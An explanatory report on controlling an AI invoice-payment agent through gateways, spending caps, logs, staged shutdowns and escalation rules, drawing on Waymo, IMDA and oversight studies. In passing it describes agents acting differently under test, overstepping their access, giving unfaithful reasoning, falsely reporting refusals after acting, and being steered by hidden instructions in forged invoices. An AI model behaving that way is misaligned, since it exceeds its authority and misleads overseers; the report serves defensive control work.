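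Despite this record, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure, and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

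Waymo's freeway driving in California was halted for the second time in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had previously suspended highway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Those corrective actions evidently did not solve the problem.

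The ban could cause injuries if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often than Waymo does on freeways. An average over all of Waymo's driving can't establish whether they do, and it doesn't measure the risk to a construction crew. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the regulator acted on near misses. An invoice company could do the same and demote its agent when a bank happens to reject a payment to a fraudster, without waiting for one to go through. It should also ask for new evidence after a repair, since a fix that hasn't been tested on the original problem may not work.

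The comparison between self-driving cars and payment agents has limits. A crash is hard to miss, but a wrong payment can go unnoticed in the accounts for a year. Fraudsters will also look for weaknesses in a payment agent, whereas road hazards such as roadworks are not designed to exploit a car's weaknesses. Waymo can pool the miles of a large fleet, but two companies that buy the same invoice agent will give it different tools, rules and suppliers, so one company's clean record is weak evidence for the other. Finally, nobody outside the company is responsible for reducing its agent's autonomy.

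### If the agent behaves differently in a test

All this evidence is reliable only if the agent behaves at work as it did in the test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that it may not. A model that can detect testing might follow rules during a test that it would otherwise break. Its behavior may also differ for more ordinary reasons, such as test invoices being neater than real ones.

Shadow running narrows the gap because the invoices are real, but can't close it, because an agent might still notice that its payments never appear in the bank statement. The company therefore has to keep measuring the agent's behavior after granting it autonomy, and the agent should have no way to predict which payments the auditor will examine.

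Checking a random sample of 300 payments each month takes 15 hours. If the agent's error rate rose to 0.5%, the sample would have a 78% chance of containing at least one error in the first month. But it has only a 3% chance of including any given payment, so if the agent misbehaved only once, when the stakes were high, the sample would probably miss it. The auditor should also check every large payment and every first payment to a new account.

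## How can an agent's actions be limited, traced, stopped and undone?

An audit sample finds wrong payments after the money has gone. To prevent them, or at least keep them small, the company needs controls that act while the agent is working.

### Limits that software enforces

The invoice company could write in the agent's prompt that it must never change a supplier's bank details. The model would usually comply, but it also reads a lot of other text, including every invoice, and that text can outweigh the instruction. If the company instead gave the agent a login that can't edit account numbers, the database would refuse the change whatever the model concluded. Jason Lemkin had only a written instruction to protect his live database from Replit's agent.

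IMDA prefers fixed rules in the system around the agent, especially for risky actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, where a second model may be the better check. A fixed rule can check whether an account is on the approved list, but it can't detect whether an email to one supplier reveals another's prices.

Checks that try to recognise harmful actions miss some of them. In ToolSafe, an experiment Koch cites, checking each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and slightly improved the agents' legitimate work. About a third of the harmful calls still got through, which is too many for payments.

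To apply least privilege, the company can give the agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent has to read orders and deliveries, draft accounting entries and submit payments to approved accounts. It doesn't need to read payroll files, delete records or edit the supplier file. Its permissions can also change as it works. It might have only read access until an invoice passes the matching check, then receive permission to pay that one invoice. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions because their access was broader than their intended authority.

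The natural place to enforce these limits is a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that checks every request. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checking each request separately, because a permission checked at start-up may since have lapsed. The gateway must also be the only route to the bank, because a limit on the payment tool achieves little if the agent can open the bank's website in a browser.

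The gateway can also cap spending. The company pays about 500 invoices a day, worth one million euros in total, or 125,000 euros an hour over an eight-hour day. A cap of 250,000 euros an hour would leave room for busy periods. If people need two hours to notice a fault and another hour to stop the agent, it can pay out at most 750,000 euros in that time. Without a cap, it might have submitted the whole month's payments, which total 20 million euros over 20 working days. The largest possible loss is the cap multiplied by the time needed to notice the fault and stop the agent, so halving that time reduces it as much as halving the cap.

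A patient fraudster could stay well below 250,000 euros an hour, so the company also needs narrower caps. It might limit payments to any account added in the past 30 days to 5,000 euros in total and refer any payment that would exceed that limit to the supervisor.

### Keeping the agent away from what it does not need

The company can also split the work so that the agent reading suppliers' letters cannot pay anyone. A second agent makes the payments and receives only fixed fields from the first, such as an order number and an amount. IMDA recommends such structured messages because free text can carry unintended instructions from one agent to another. The fields can still contain a wrong amount, so the second agent or the gateway has to compare them with the order.

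Each agent should also run in an isolated environment. In the report of the International Scientific Exchange, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's argument that isolation must cover both files and network connections. Limits on files protect sensitive system files from changes, limits on the network prevent data from leaving, and each is much weaker without the other.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, applies several of these measures to its payroll agent. According to IMDA's case study, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, limits expense claims, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit.

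A ceiling on the total would not stop the agent from paying the wrong people. Terminal 3 reduces that risk by keeping salaries and bank account numbers inside the secure hardware, so the agent sees only reference codes. IMDA reports no error rates for the system, but the design is worth copying. If the invoice agent could only request a payment to "supplier 4417", and the payment system looked up the account, the agent could not directly pay an account number printed on a forged invoice.

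### Whose authority is the agent using?

The gateway can apply the right limits only if it can identify the agent making each request. Each agent therefore needs its own credential, such as a cryptographic key that proves its identity. If three agents share a login, the log cannot show which one made a payment, and the company cannot block one without blocking all three.

IMDA recommends linking each agent's identity to a person, department or supervising agent responsible for it, and issuing all identities from a central register. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that systems refuse any agent or key missing from the register, and that organisations regularly compare the register with the agents actually running. This comparison would reveal unauthorised agents and outdated entries for agents that have been replaced. To retire an agent properly, an organisation has to revoke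 its credentials, end its background tasks and keep its logs.

An agent's authority should expire when the job ends, and it should never exceed the authority of the person who delegated it. If the payments manager may approve up to 10,000 euros, an agent acting for her should not be able to pay 15,000. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this. A system that also checked the requester's permissions would have refused.

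For any request, the agent should have only the permissions that the current task needs and that both the agent and the requester are allowed to use.

### Where login systems fail

Most login systems are designed for one person with a fixed set of permissions, which doesn't suit an agent that works for several people. Suppose the invoice agent serves the manager, who can approve payments, as well as a clerk who can edit drafts and an auditor who can only read. If the agent's login combines all their permissions, the clerk can use it to approve payments. If it has only the permissions they share, it can only read. The system has to decide what to allow for each request, so it must identify whom the agent is serving at that moment.

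Even if the database limits what each user can see, an agent may remember something it read for a manager and repeat it to a clerk. The database cannot prevent this, because the agent already has the information. Keeping a separate memory for each user is more reliable than instructing the agent to be discreet.

An agent can also create sub-agents to handle parts of its task. If the invoice agent creates 40 sub-agents for 40 disputed invoices and gives each a copy of its own credential, every sub-agent can do everything the parent can, and the log shows a single actor. Registering each sub-agent like a new employee would take longer than the task itself.

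A better solution is for a central service to issue each sub-agent a temporary credential with narrower permissions. The credential would record the chain of authority, from the manager to the invoice agent to the sub-agent for invoice 23. Bengio and colleagues report growing support for this approach, in which an agent proves who it is and on whose behalf it acts instead of posing as the user. Researchers have proposed ways to add it to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "log in with Google" buttons, so companies may not need an entirely new system.

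A company also has to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which someone authorised it. If a manager starts an agent on a task on Friday and leaves the company on Monday, the agent's authority should end when her access does, and her successor should have to renew it.

### What NIST has done on agent identity

NIST has asked many of the right questions about agent identity but has not yet answered them. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper's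 premise is that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation on shared credentials.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and a project to demonstrate agent identity in practice is planned, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session description from the digital identity conference Identiverse. But on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) refers to a "potential" project and asks whether a demonstration would be the most useful result.

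In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the temporary digital passes that software uses to reach other systems. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They are for US government agencies and cloud providers, but any company that wants to stop an agent quickly has to be able to revoke that agent's tokens.

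### What a log has to record

Suppose the company ignored the advice above and let its agent edit the supplier file. At 10:02 on a Monday, the agent reads a forged letter and replaces a supplier's account number. To reconstruct the decision later, an investigator would need the following entries:

| Question | What the log records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom? | Agent, model version and chain of delegation | Invoice agent, for the payments manager |
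| What did it read? | Exact inputs and their sources | The letter, the email that carried it and the old supplier record |
| What did it do? | The tool it called and every value it sent | Changed the account number of supplier 4417 |
| Why did the system allow it? | The rule or approval that applied | The agent had permission to edit the file |
| What happened? | The response from the other system | The database confirmed the change at 10:02 |

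All the entries need a common reference number, so the investigator can follow the false account number from the letter to the supplier file and to any payment. At 20 steps per invoice, the agent produces 200,000 entries a month. Nobody can read them all, so IMDA suggests giving priority to high-risk activities, such as database changes and financial transactions.

The gateway should write the log, because an agent that writes its own can leave things out or get them wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate advises denying agents write access to logs, requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted, and comparing agents' reports with independent records. For the invoice agent, the best independent record is the bank statement.

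Bengio and colleagues also recommend recording the model's written reasoning, including plans it rejected. This record can suggest where to look, but it is not always a faithful account of why the model acted, as Anthropic research they cite confirms. The agent might write that it changed the account because "the letter matched the supplier's records" when it had relied only on the supplier's name.

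An investigator can test such an explanation by rerunning the case in a closed environment. If the agent changes the account in 19 of 20 runs with the original letter, and still does so in 18 of 20 when the address no longer matches the records, the match probably had little to do with its decision. Repeated runs are necessary because the same input can produce different actions. The test is possible only if the log contains the original inputs, instructions and settings, and the company still has access to the same version of the model.

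### Halting an agent, step by step

An off-switch stops the agent but leaves the false account number in the file. A complete halt has six steps:

1. **Detect the problem.** The supplier might call to say it never changed banks, or an automatic alert might report an unusual number of edits. IMDA suggests leaving minor alerts for scheduled review and pausing the agent for serious ones until a person has looked.
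2. **Stop new actions.** The gateway refuses further requests, and the payment queue stops sending payments to the bank. This mechanism has to run outside the agent, so that it works whether or not the model cooperates.
3. **Revoke credentials.** The company cancels the agent's keys and tokens in every system that accepts them.
4. **Stop sub-agents.** It also cancels scheduled jobs and any tasks waiting in a queue.
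5. **Settle half-finished transactions.** Staff compare the bank's records with the accounts. If the bank has paid an invoice that the accounts still show as unpaid, they record the payment so that nobody makes it again.
6. **Restore.** Staff save a copy of the agent's memory and settings for the investigation, return damaged records to their last correct state, and restart the agent only after fixing the cause.

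The order of these steps matters because revoking credentials mid-transaction may cut the agent off between making a payment and recording it. Waiting briefly for started actions to finish leaves less to clean up. But if an attacker may be controlling the agent, the company should revoke its credentials at once and accept the extra cleanup. Either way, staff need their own recovery login for the last two steps, because the agent's login will no longer work.

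Stopping everything also delays about 500 payments a day, which could make people reluctant to use the switch. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, offers increasingly strong responses, from slowing the agent's tool calls to isolating sensitive resources and then shutting the agent down permanently. The invoice company could first block changes to bank details and payments to recently changed accounts while ordinary payments continue. It should also rehearse the full halt and measure the time between the order and the agent's last action, since the loss calculation above depends on that time.

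### Work the agent has already delegated

Step 4 is harder than it looks. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticised the University of California, Berkeley's risk management profile for agents. The profile recommends automatic and manual shutdowns, but the article argues that it treats the agent as a single thing to switch off. By the time someone uses the switch, the agent may have delegated tasks, distributed keys and started parallel work, which shutting down the original agent does not stop, according to the article.

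It proposes four remedies. The kill switch should save the agent's state and keep a log that nobody can alter. A rollback control should quarantine the agent and reverse its changes. Containment should cover messages between agents, to stop bad instructions from spreading. Limits on speed, spending and scope should apply from the start, so that less damage builds up before anyone needs the switch.

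The objection is correct and the remedies are sensible, but the article does not test them. They come from the author's own catalogue of 48 controls, and they depend on the company knowing which sub-agents exist. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that every delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. With that record, the company can find every sub-agent whose authority came from the invoice agent and revoke that authority for all of them together.

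Expiring credentials provide a backup if the record is incomplete. If each sub-agent's credential lasts ten minutes and the central service renews it only while the parent's authority is valid, no sub-agent can continue for more than ten minutes after the parent loses its authority. If the cap of 250,000 euros an hour applies to the parent and its sub-agents together, they can pay out about 42,000 euros in that time. If each of ten sub-agents had its own cap, they could pay out ten times as much. Shorter credential lifetimes would reduce the loss further, but a brief failure of the central service would then stop legitimate work too.

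Limiting how many sub-agents can exist at once, and whether they can create more, also helps. Anthropic sets such limits in its Managed Agents service, according to Bengio and colleagues. None of these measures can recall work that has already left the company. If the agent has asked a supplier to ship goods, the company can only send a cancellation, which may not arrive in time.

### Undoing a wrong change of bank details

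Suppose the supplier whose details the agent changed on Monday has three invoices due that evening, each for 2,000 euros. What the company can undo depends on when it notices:

| When the company notices | What has happened | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:02 | The agent has read the letter but changed nothing | It can discard the letter |
| Monday afternoon | The supplier file and the evening's payment list contain the false account | It can correct both |
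| Monday evening | The bank has the payment list but has not executed it | It can ask the bank to cancel the payments |
| Tuesday | The bank has paid | It can correct its records and ask for the money back |

Restoring the supplier file on Monday afternoon would not be enough, because the payment list has its own copy of the account number. The company has to use the log to find everywhere the number was copied. It should also check the other changes the agent made that day, in case the same fraudster sent more than one letter.

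By Tuesday, a true reversal is no longer possible. The bank may be able to recall the payments, but a thief has good reason to move the money first. The company still owes the real supplier 6,000 euros, so it has to pay again and loses whatever it cannot recover. If the agent also emailed the fraudster a copy of the supplier's recent invoices, nothing can make that information confidential again.

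Bengio and colleagues mention Google Cloud's proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The company could bundle the new account number with every payment list that uses it. Emails and payments should stay outside the bundle, because reversing the database entry does not recall a sent email or an executed payment. They should go out only after the bundle has passed its checks.

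A delay is probably the cheapest protection. The company could hold new bank details and the evening's payments to that supplier for three working days, and notify the supplier at its old contact address. A supplier that had really changed banks would get its money a few days late, but one that had not would have time to object while the company could still undo everything. If the false account was not caught during the wait, the 5,000-euro cap on new accounts would let two of the three invoices through and send the third to the supervisor.

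## When should an agent stop and ask, and who should answer?

A cap that sends the third invoice to the supervisor is a simple form of escalation, which means passing a decision or a problem to someone with more authority. The company has to decide what triggers escalation, what the agent sends, who receives it, and what happens if nobody replies.

### What should make the agent stop

IMDA suggests requiring approval in four situations:

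| Trigger | IMDA's examples | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data, actions that may create legal liability | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Irreversible | Deleting data permanently, sending messages, making payments | Paying an account for the first time |
| Atypical | Opening a system outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Paying three times a supplier's usual amount |
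| User-defined | Purchases above an amount the user chose | Paying a supplier with whom the manager has a dispute |

The company could escalate only payments that are large, unusual or to a new account. Escalating every irreversible action would include every payment and bring back the 500 hours of checking. IMDA evidently doesn't intend this, since it accepts that agents can make small payments without approval.

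Software outside the agent can apply these triggers even if the agent notices nothing wrong. A fifth trigger, the agent's own uncertainty, is less dependable but can catch cases that no rule covers, such as a credit note that could belong to either of two orders. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent only the user can settle. The invoice agent can look up whether the goods arrived, but it has to ask whether the manager wants to pay a struggling supplier early.

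### When is a question worth its cost?

Suppose a review costs c, an error costs L, and the agent has a chance p of being wrong. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the company pays c and still expects to lose (1 − d)pL, because the reviewer catches only a share d of errors. Asking is cheaper when c + (1 − d)pL < pL, which simplifies to:

p > c/(dL)

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove this rule for a reviewer who catches every error. They also prove that the expected cost rises if the agent consistently overestimates or underestimates p.

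An escalated invoice takes longer than a routine check because the reviewer may have to call the warehouse. If each one takes nine minutes, the 200 invoices a month that the agent refers at level 4 would take 30 hours instead of ten. If an hour of the reviewer's time costs 40 euros, c is 6 euros. If an error loses the full 2,000 euros and the reviewer catches every error (d is 1), the agent should ask when the chance of error exceeds 0.3%. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.5%.

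With a perfect reviewer, a missed error costs as much as 333 unnecessary questions, so the formula favours asking even when the reviewer will approve nearly every payment. But a reviewer who approves hundreds of correct payments in a row may stop reading them, which lowers d and makes each question less useful.

The company can also use the formula to set a payment limit that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. If the agent pays one in a thousand invoices wrongly, regardless of their size, a review is worth its cost for invoices above 6,000 euros if the reviewer catches every error, or above 10,000 euros if the reviewer catches 60% of them.

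The formula is much less useful for catastrophic losses. If an error could cost one million euros, the threshold falls to six in a million, and the company would need about 500,000 cases without an error to show that the agent's error rate is that low. Like any average, the formula also doesn't account for whether the company could survive the loss. A fixed rule that sends every change of bank details to a person, however confident the agent is, works better here.

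### Do agents know when to ask?

Even for ordinary invoices, the threshold works only if the agent's estimates are well calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents judge solutions to 100 programming tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. Confidence was also nearly as high for solutions that failed as for those that worked. Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

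*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more positive about confidence scores for ranking cases, but finds that they can't be used as probabilities without recalibration. The invoice company could therefore test whether the scores help it pick the 200 riskiest invoices each month, but it should not rely on the raw scores to distinguish a 0.2% risk from a 0.4% risk.

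Models also differ in how much risk they accept before escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan, and told them how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-nano escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 91%, while GPT-5-mini escalated that often only when the accuracy fell to about 53%. Switching models could therefore change how many questions reach the supervisor, even if the company's rules stay the same.

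GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% when the researchers stated the costs and allowed more reasoning. Another small model, trained on worked cost calculations, chose correctly almost 100% of the time, but only about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure. The model had learned the arithmetic but still needed a reliable error rate. The company can measure error rates for each kind of invoice and have the gateway apply the threshold.

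Agents also often fail to notice that information is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or obscured several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those gaps. With full information, the models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts, but they solved only 4% to 24% if they had to judge when to ask.

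The test is harsh. The researchers chose gaps that no agent could fill by searching or guessing, and an agent failed if it missed even one, so the results don't show how often agents would fail in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks and vice versa, so the weakness seems at least partly fixable.

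*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask too little or too much. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, which matters for a company whose invoices may show a different account number from its supplier file.

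The models were no more likely to hold back on tasks that involved changing something than on tasks that only required a report. Some cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had read it. In 2.6% of all cases that called for restraint, the agent acted and then reported that it had refused.

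In another 18%, the agent held back but did not clearly refuse or ask. An invoice could then sit unpaid without anyone knowing why, so the company's software should flag any invoice that has made no progress for a day.

These studies do not cover the newest models, but newer models are not always better at asking. In *AgentAbstain*, later Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, but this does not show whether it asks about the right things.

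A company can measure how often an agent asks unnecessarily by counting the escalations that changed nothing, and how often it fails to ask by counting the errors in an audit sample that it should have escalated. The company should give the missed errors more weight because they do much more harm than unnecessary questions.

### What the agent should send

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, instead of long logs. The reviewer can approve or reject a simple action but should be able to edit a complex plan. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason for the decision.

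A useful message from the invoice agent might read: "Supplier 4417 delivered 80 of 100 chairs but billed us for 100. Should I pay 1,600 euros now or hold the full 2,000 until the rest arrive? Payment is due on Friday. I will hold it if nobody answers." The message should link to the order and the delivery note so the reviewer can check the facts. A vaguer question, such as "Is this invoice OK?", would leave the reviewer to find the problem.

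Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how such rules can work in practice. According to IMDA's case study, its default rules are:

| Action | Approval |
|---|---|
| Read files | None |
| Edit files | Required, and valid for one session |
| Run system commands | Required, and permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the internet | Required |
| Use an outside tool | Depends on lists of what to allow, ask about or deny, with a trust check for each new tool server |

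Users and organisations can loosen the defaults for a prototype or tighten them for a project with access to live systems. CodeBuddy can also ask again about a command the user has already approved. For example, if a developer allows a command that downloads a page of documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval.

CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language. In one example, it proposes a database backup and explains where it will save the copy, that the user will need a password, and that the original will not change. This is much easier to check than the command itself. But the explanation calls the backup a "read-only operation", which could distract the user from the second copy of all the data, and someone still has to ask who can open the folder that holds it.

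Permanent approval also seems lenient for system commands, which can do more damage than many file edits. IMDA reports no figures on how often CodeBuddy's users catch mistakes.

### Who should answer

Some questions can go to a stronger model instead of a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a weaker model pass a task to a stronger one when its estimated chance of failure is high. This could help with a blurred scan, but the stronger model has no authority to settle a dispute with a supplier. The method also depends on those estimates being well calibrated, and most of the evidence for it comes from simulations.

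For questions that need a person, the payments manager could make a senior clerk the first reviewer and remain the owner of the process. The chain above the clerk might look like this:

| Who | What reaches them | Time to respond | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer (senior clerk) | Unclear invoices, payments above the limit | One working day | The agent |
| Process owner (payments manager) | Unanswered questions, repeated errors | Four hours | The agent |
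| Risk function (risk officer) | Suspected fraud, broken rules | One hour | The agent and any connected agents |
| Executives (finance director) | Confirmed losses above 10,000 euros, long halts | The same day | All automated payments |
| Board | Losses beyond what it agreed to accept | One day | The company's use of agents |
| Affected customers, suppliers and regulators | Harm to them, or incidents the company must report | The legal or contractual deadline | Depends on their legal powers |

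Anyone on this list from inside the company can halt the agent, because each hour spent waiting for permission could cost up to 250,000 euros, even with the payment cap. Restarting it can require more authority than halting it.

Suspected fraud and any concern about the payments manager's own approvals should go directly to the risk officer. External deadlines also limit how long internal escalation can take. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

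IMDA describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts reports. An owner answers for the system's use, a technology risk team advises on controls, a development team monitors it, and users approve the drafts. A company also needs to decide who takes over when one of these people or teams doesn't respond.

Several agents may need the same person at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the answer can arrive before the agent needs it. After asking, the agent can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

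The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 simulated cases, coordinating them reduced the combined burden of delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The simulated people always answered correctly, and the system had the true probability that each search would succeed, so the reduction could be smaller in a real office.

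### If nobody answers

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it. For most invoices, the resulting delay costs little. If late payment costs 10% a year, holding a 2,000-euro invoice for ten days costs about 5.50 euros, less than a review would cost. The cost is higher if the supplier stops deliveries, so the agent should ask well before the due date.

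Waiting for an answer can do much more harm when the work is urgent. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a human for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could require helping particular cars first.

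Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it decided to give the cars more information about outages so they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the need for human answers but removes a check in unusual conditions, so the new behaviour needs its own testing.

An invoice company could face a similar spike if a software update made every invoice fail to match its order. The agent should then send one question about the common cause instead of 500 separate ones.

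Automatically denying a request when nobody answers can also block an action that would prevent harm. Suppose the agent notices a forged invoice among that evening's payments but needs approval to remove it. If nobody answers, the bank pays the thief. The company should therefore choose a safe default for each action, and let the agent hold a payment without approval even if it needs approval to make one.

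### When the checkpoint comes too late

An agent may ask for approval only after it has made the decision that mattered. Suppose it mistakenly accepts a supplier's new bank details on Monday and requests approval for a payment on Friday. The request will correctly show that the account matches the supplier file, even though the agent should not have accepted the new details.

Recruitment has a similar problem. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection, according to IMDA. But if recruiters looked only at the highest-ranked candidates, the software would in effect be rejecting the rest.

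One option is for the agent to ask before it starts. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the whole plan first, and can still intervene later. Anthropic says that users tend to care most about the overall strategy and sometimes tune out repeated requests to approve single steps.

However, a plan can't cover problems that appear only during the work. In one part of *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% with only the task description. Trinh and colleagues' result suggests that approving a plan works best alongside later checkpoints.

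The company should place a checkpoint just before the first step that would be hard to undo, and have software complete every relevant check before the agent reaches it. A travel-booking agent should confirm that a new seat is available before it cancels the old flight. The invoice agent should ask before it changes the bank details, and the later payment request should show when the account number last changed and who approved the change.

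## Can people still oversee agents that work faster than they can check?

A checkpoint protects the company only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Checking every invoice takes 500 hours a month, while checking a 5% sample takes 25. The company can easily spare 25 hours, but the sample leaves 9,500 payments a month unchecked.

The supervisor could also review every payment but spend less time on each. At 16 seconds per payment, the whole month's payments would take about 45 hours. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people spent a median of 16 seconds on a plain approval request and approved 55% of the requests they should have refused.

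### Why reliable systems get less attention

Research on this problem is much older than AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work turns people into supervisors but also takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that people monitor a system less when it has been reliable, and that they lose track of what a highly automated system is doing. Automation bias can also lead them to accept a system's recommendations without looking for evidence themselves.

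Improving an agent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. If the invoice agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, a supervisor who checks every payment properly will encounter an error about once in every 50 hours of work.

### Checking without finding the error

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

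Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check the work beyond the mandatory test, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would have looked fine, and only a test with a refund or a careful reading of the code could expose the mistake. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. A payments supervisor could similarly confirm that an invoice matches its order but miss that the account number is wrong.

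Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of checking for longer.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

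### How people answer approval requests

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure could be high even if users read every one.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to frequent warnings.

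Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check. The testers also had little at stake because they were not working on their own projects, and professionals guarding their own systems may do better. But the results are bad enough that a company shouldn't assume its own reviewers are reliable without testing them.

People outside software also approve many actions that exceed what they asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to approve or reject each action allowed 40% of the seven overreaching actions. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users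 would welcome. Letting it permanently delete an old work timesheet, as 35% did, is harder to defend.

Another group in Yan's experiment first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond the request, they approved 67%. Participants reported feeling in control under every arrangement Yan tested, so a company can't find out whether oversight works by asking its reviewers whether they feel in control.

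Better permission requests seem to help. Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

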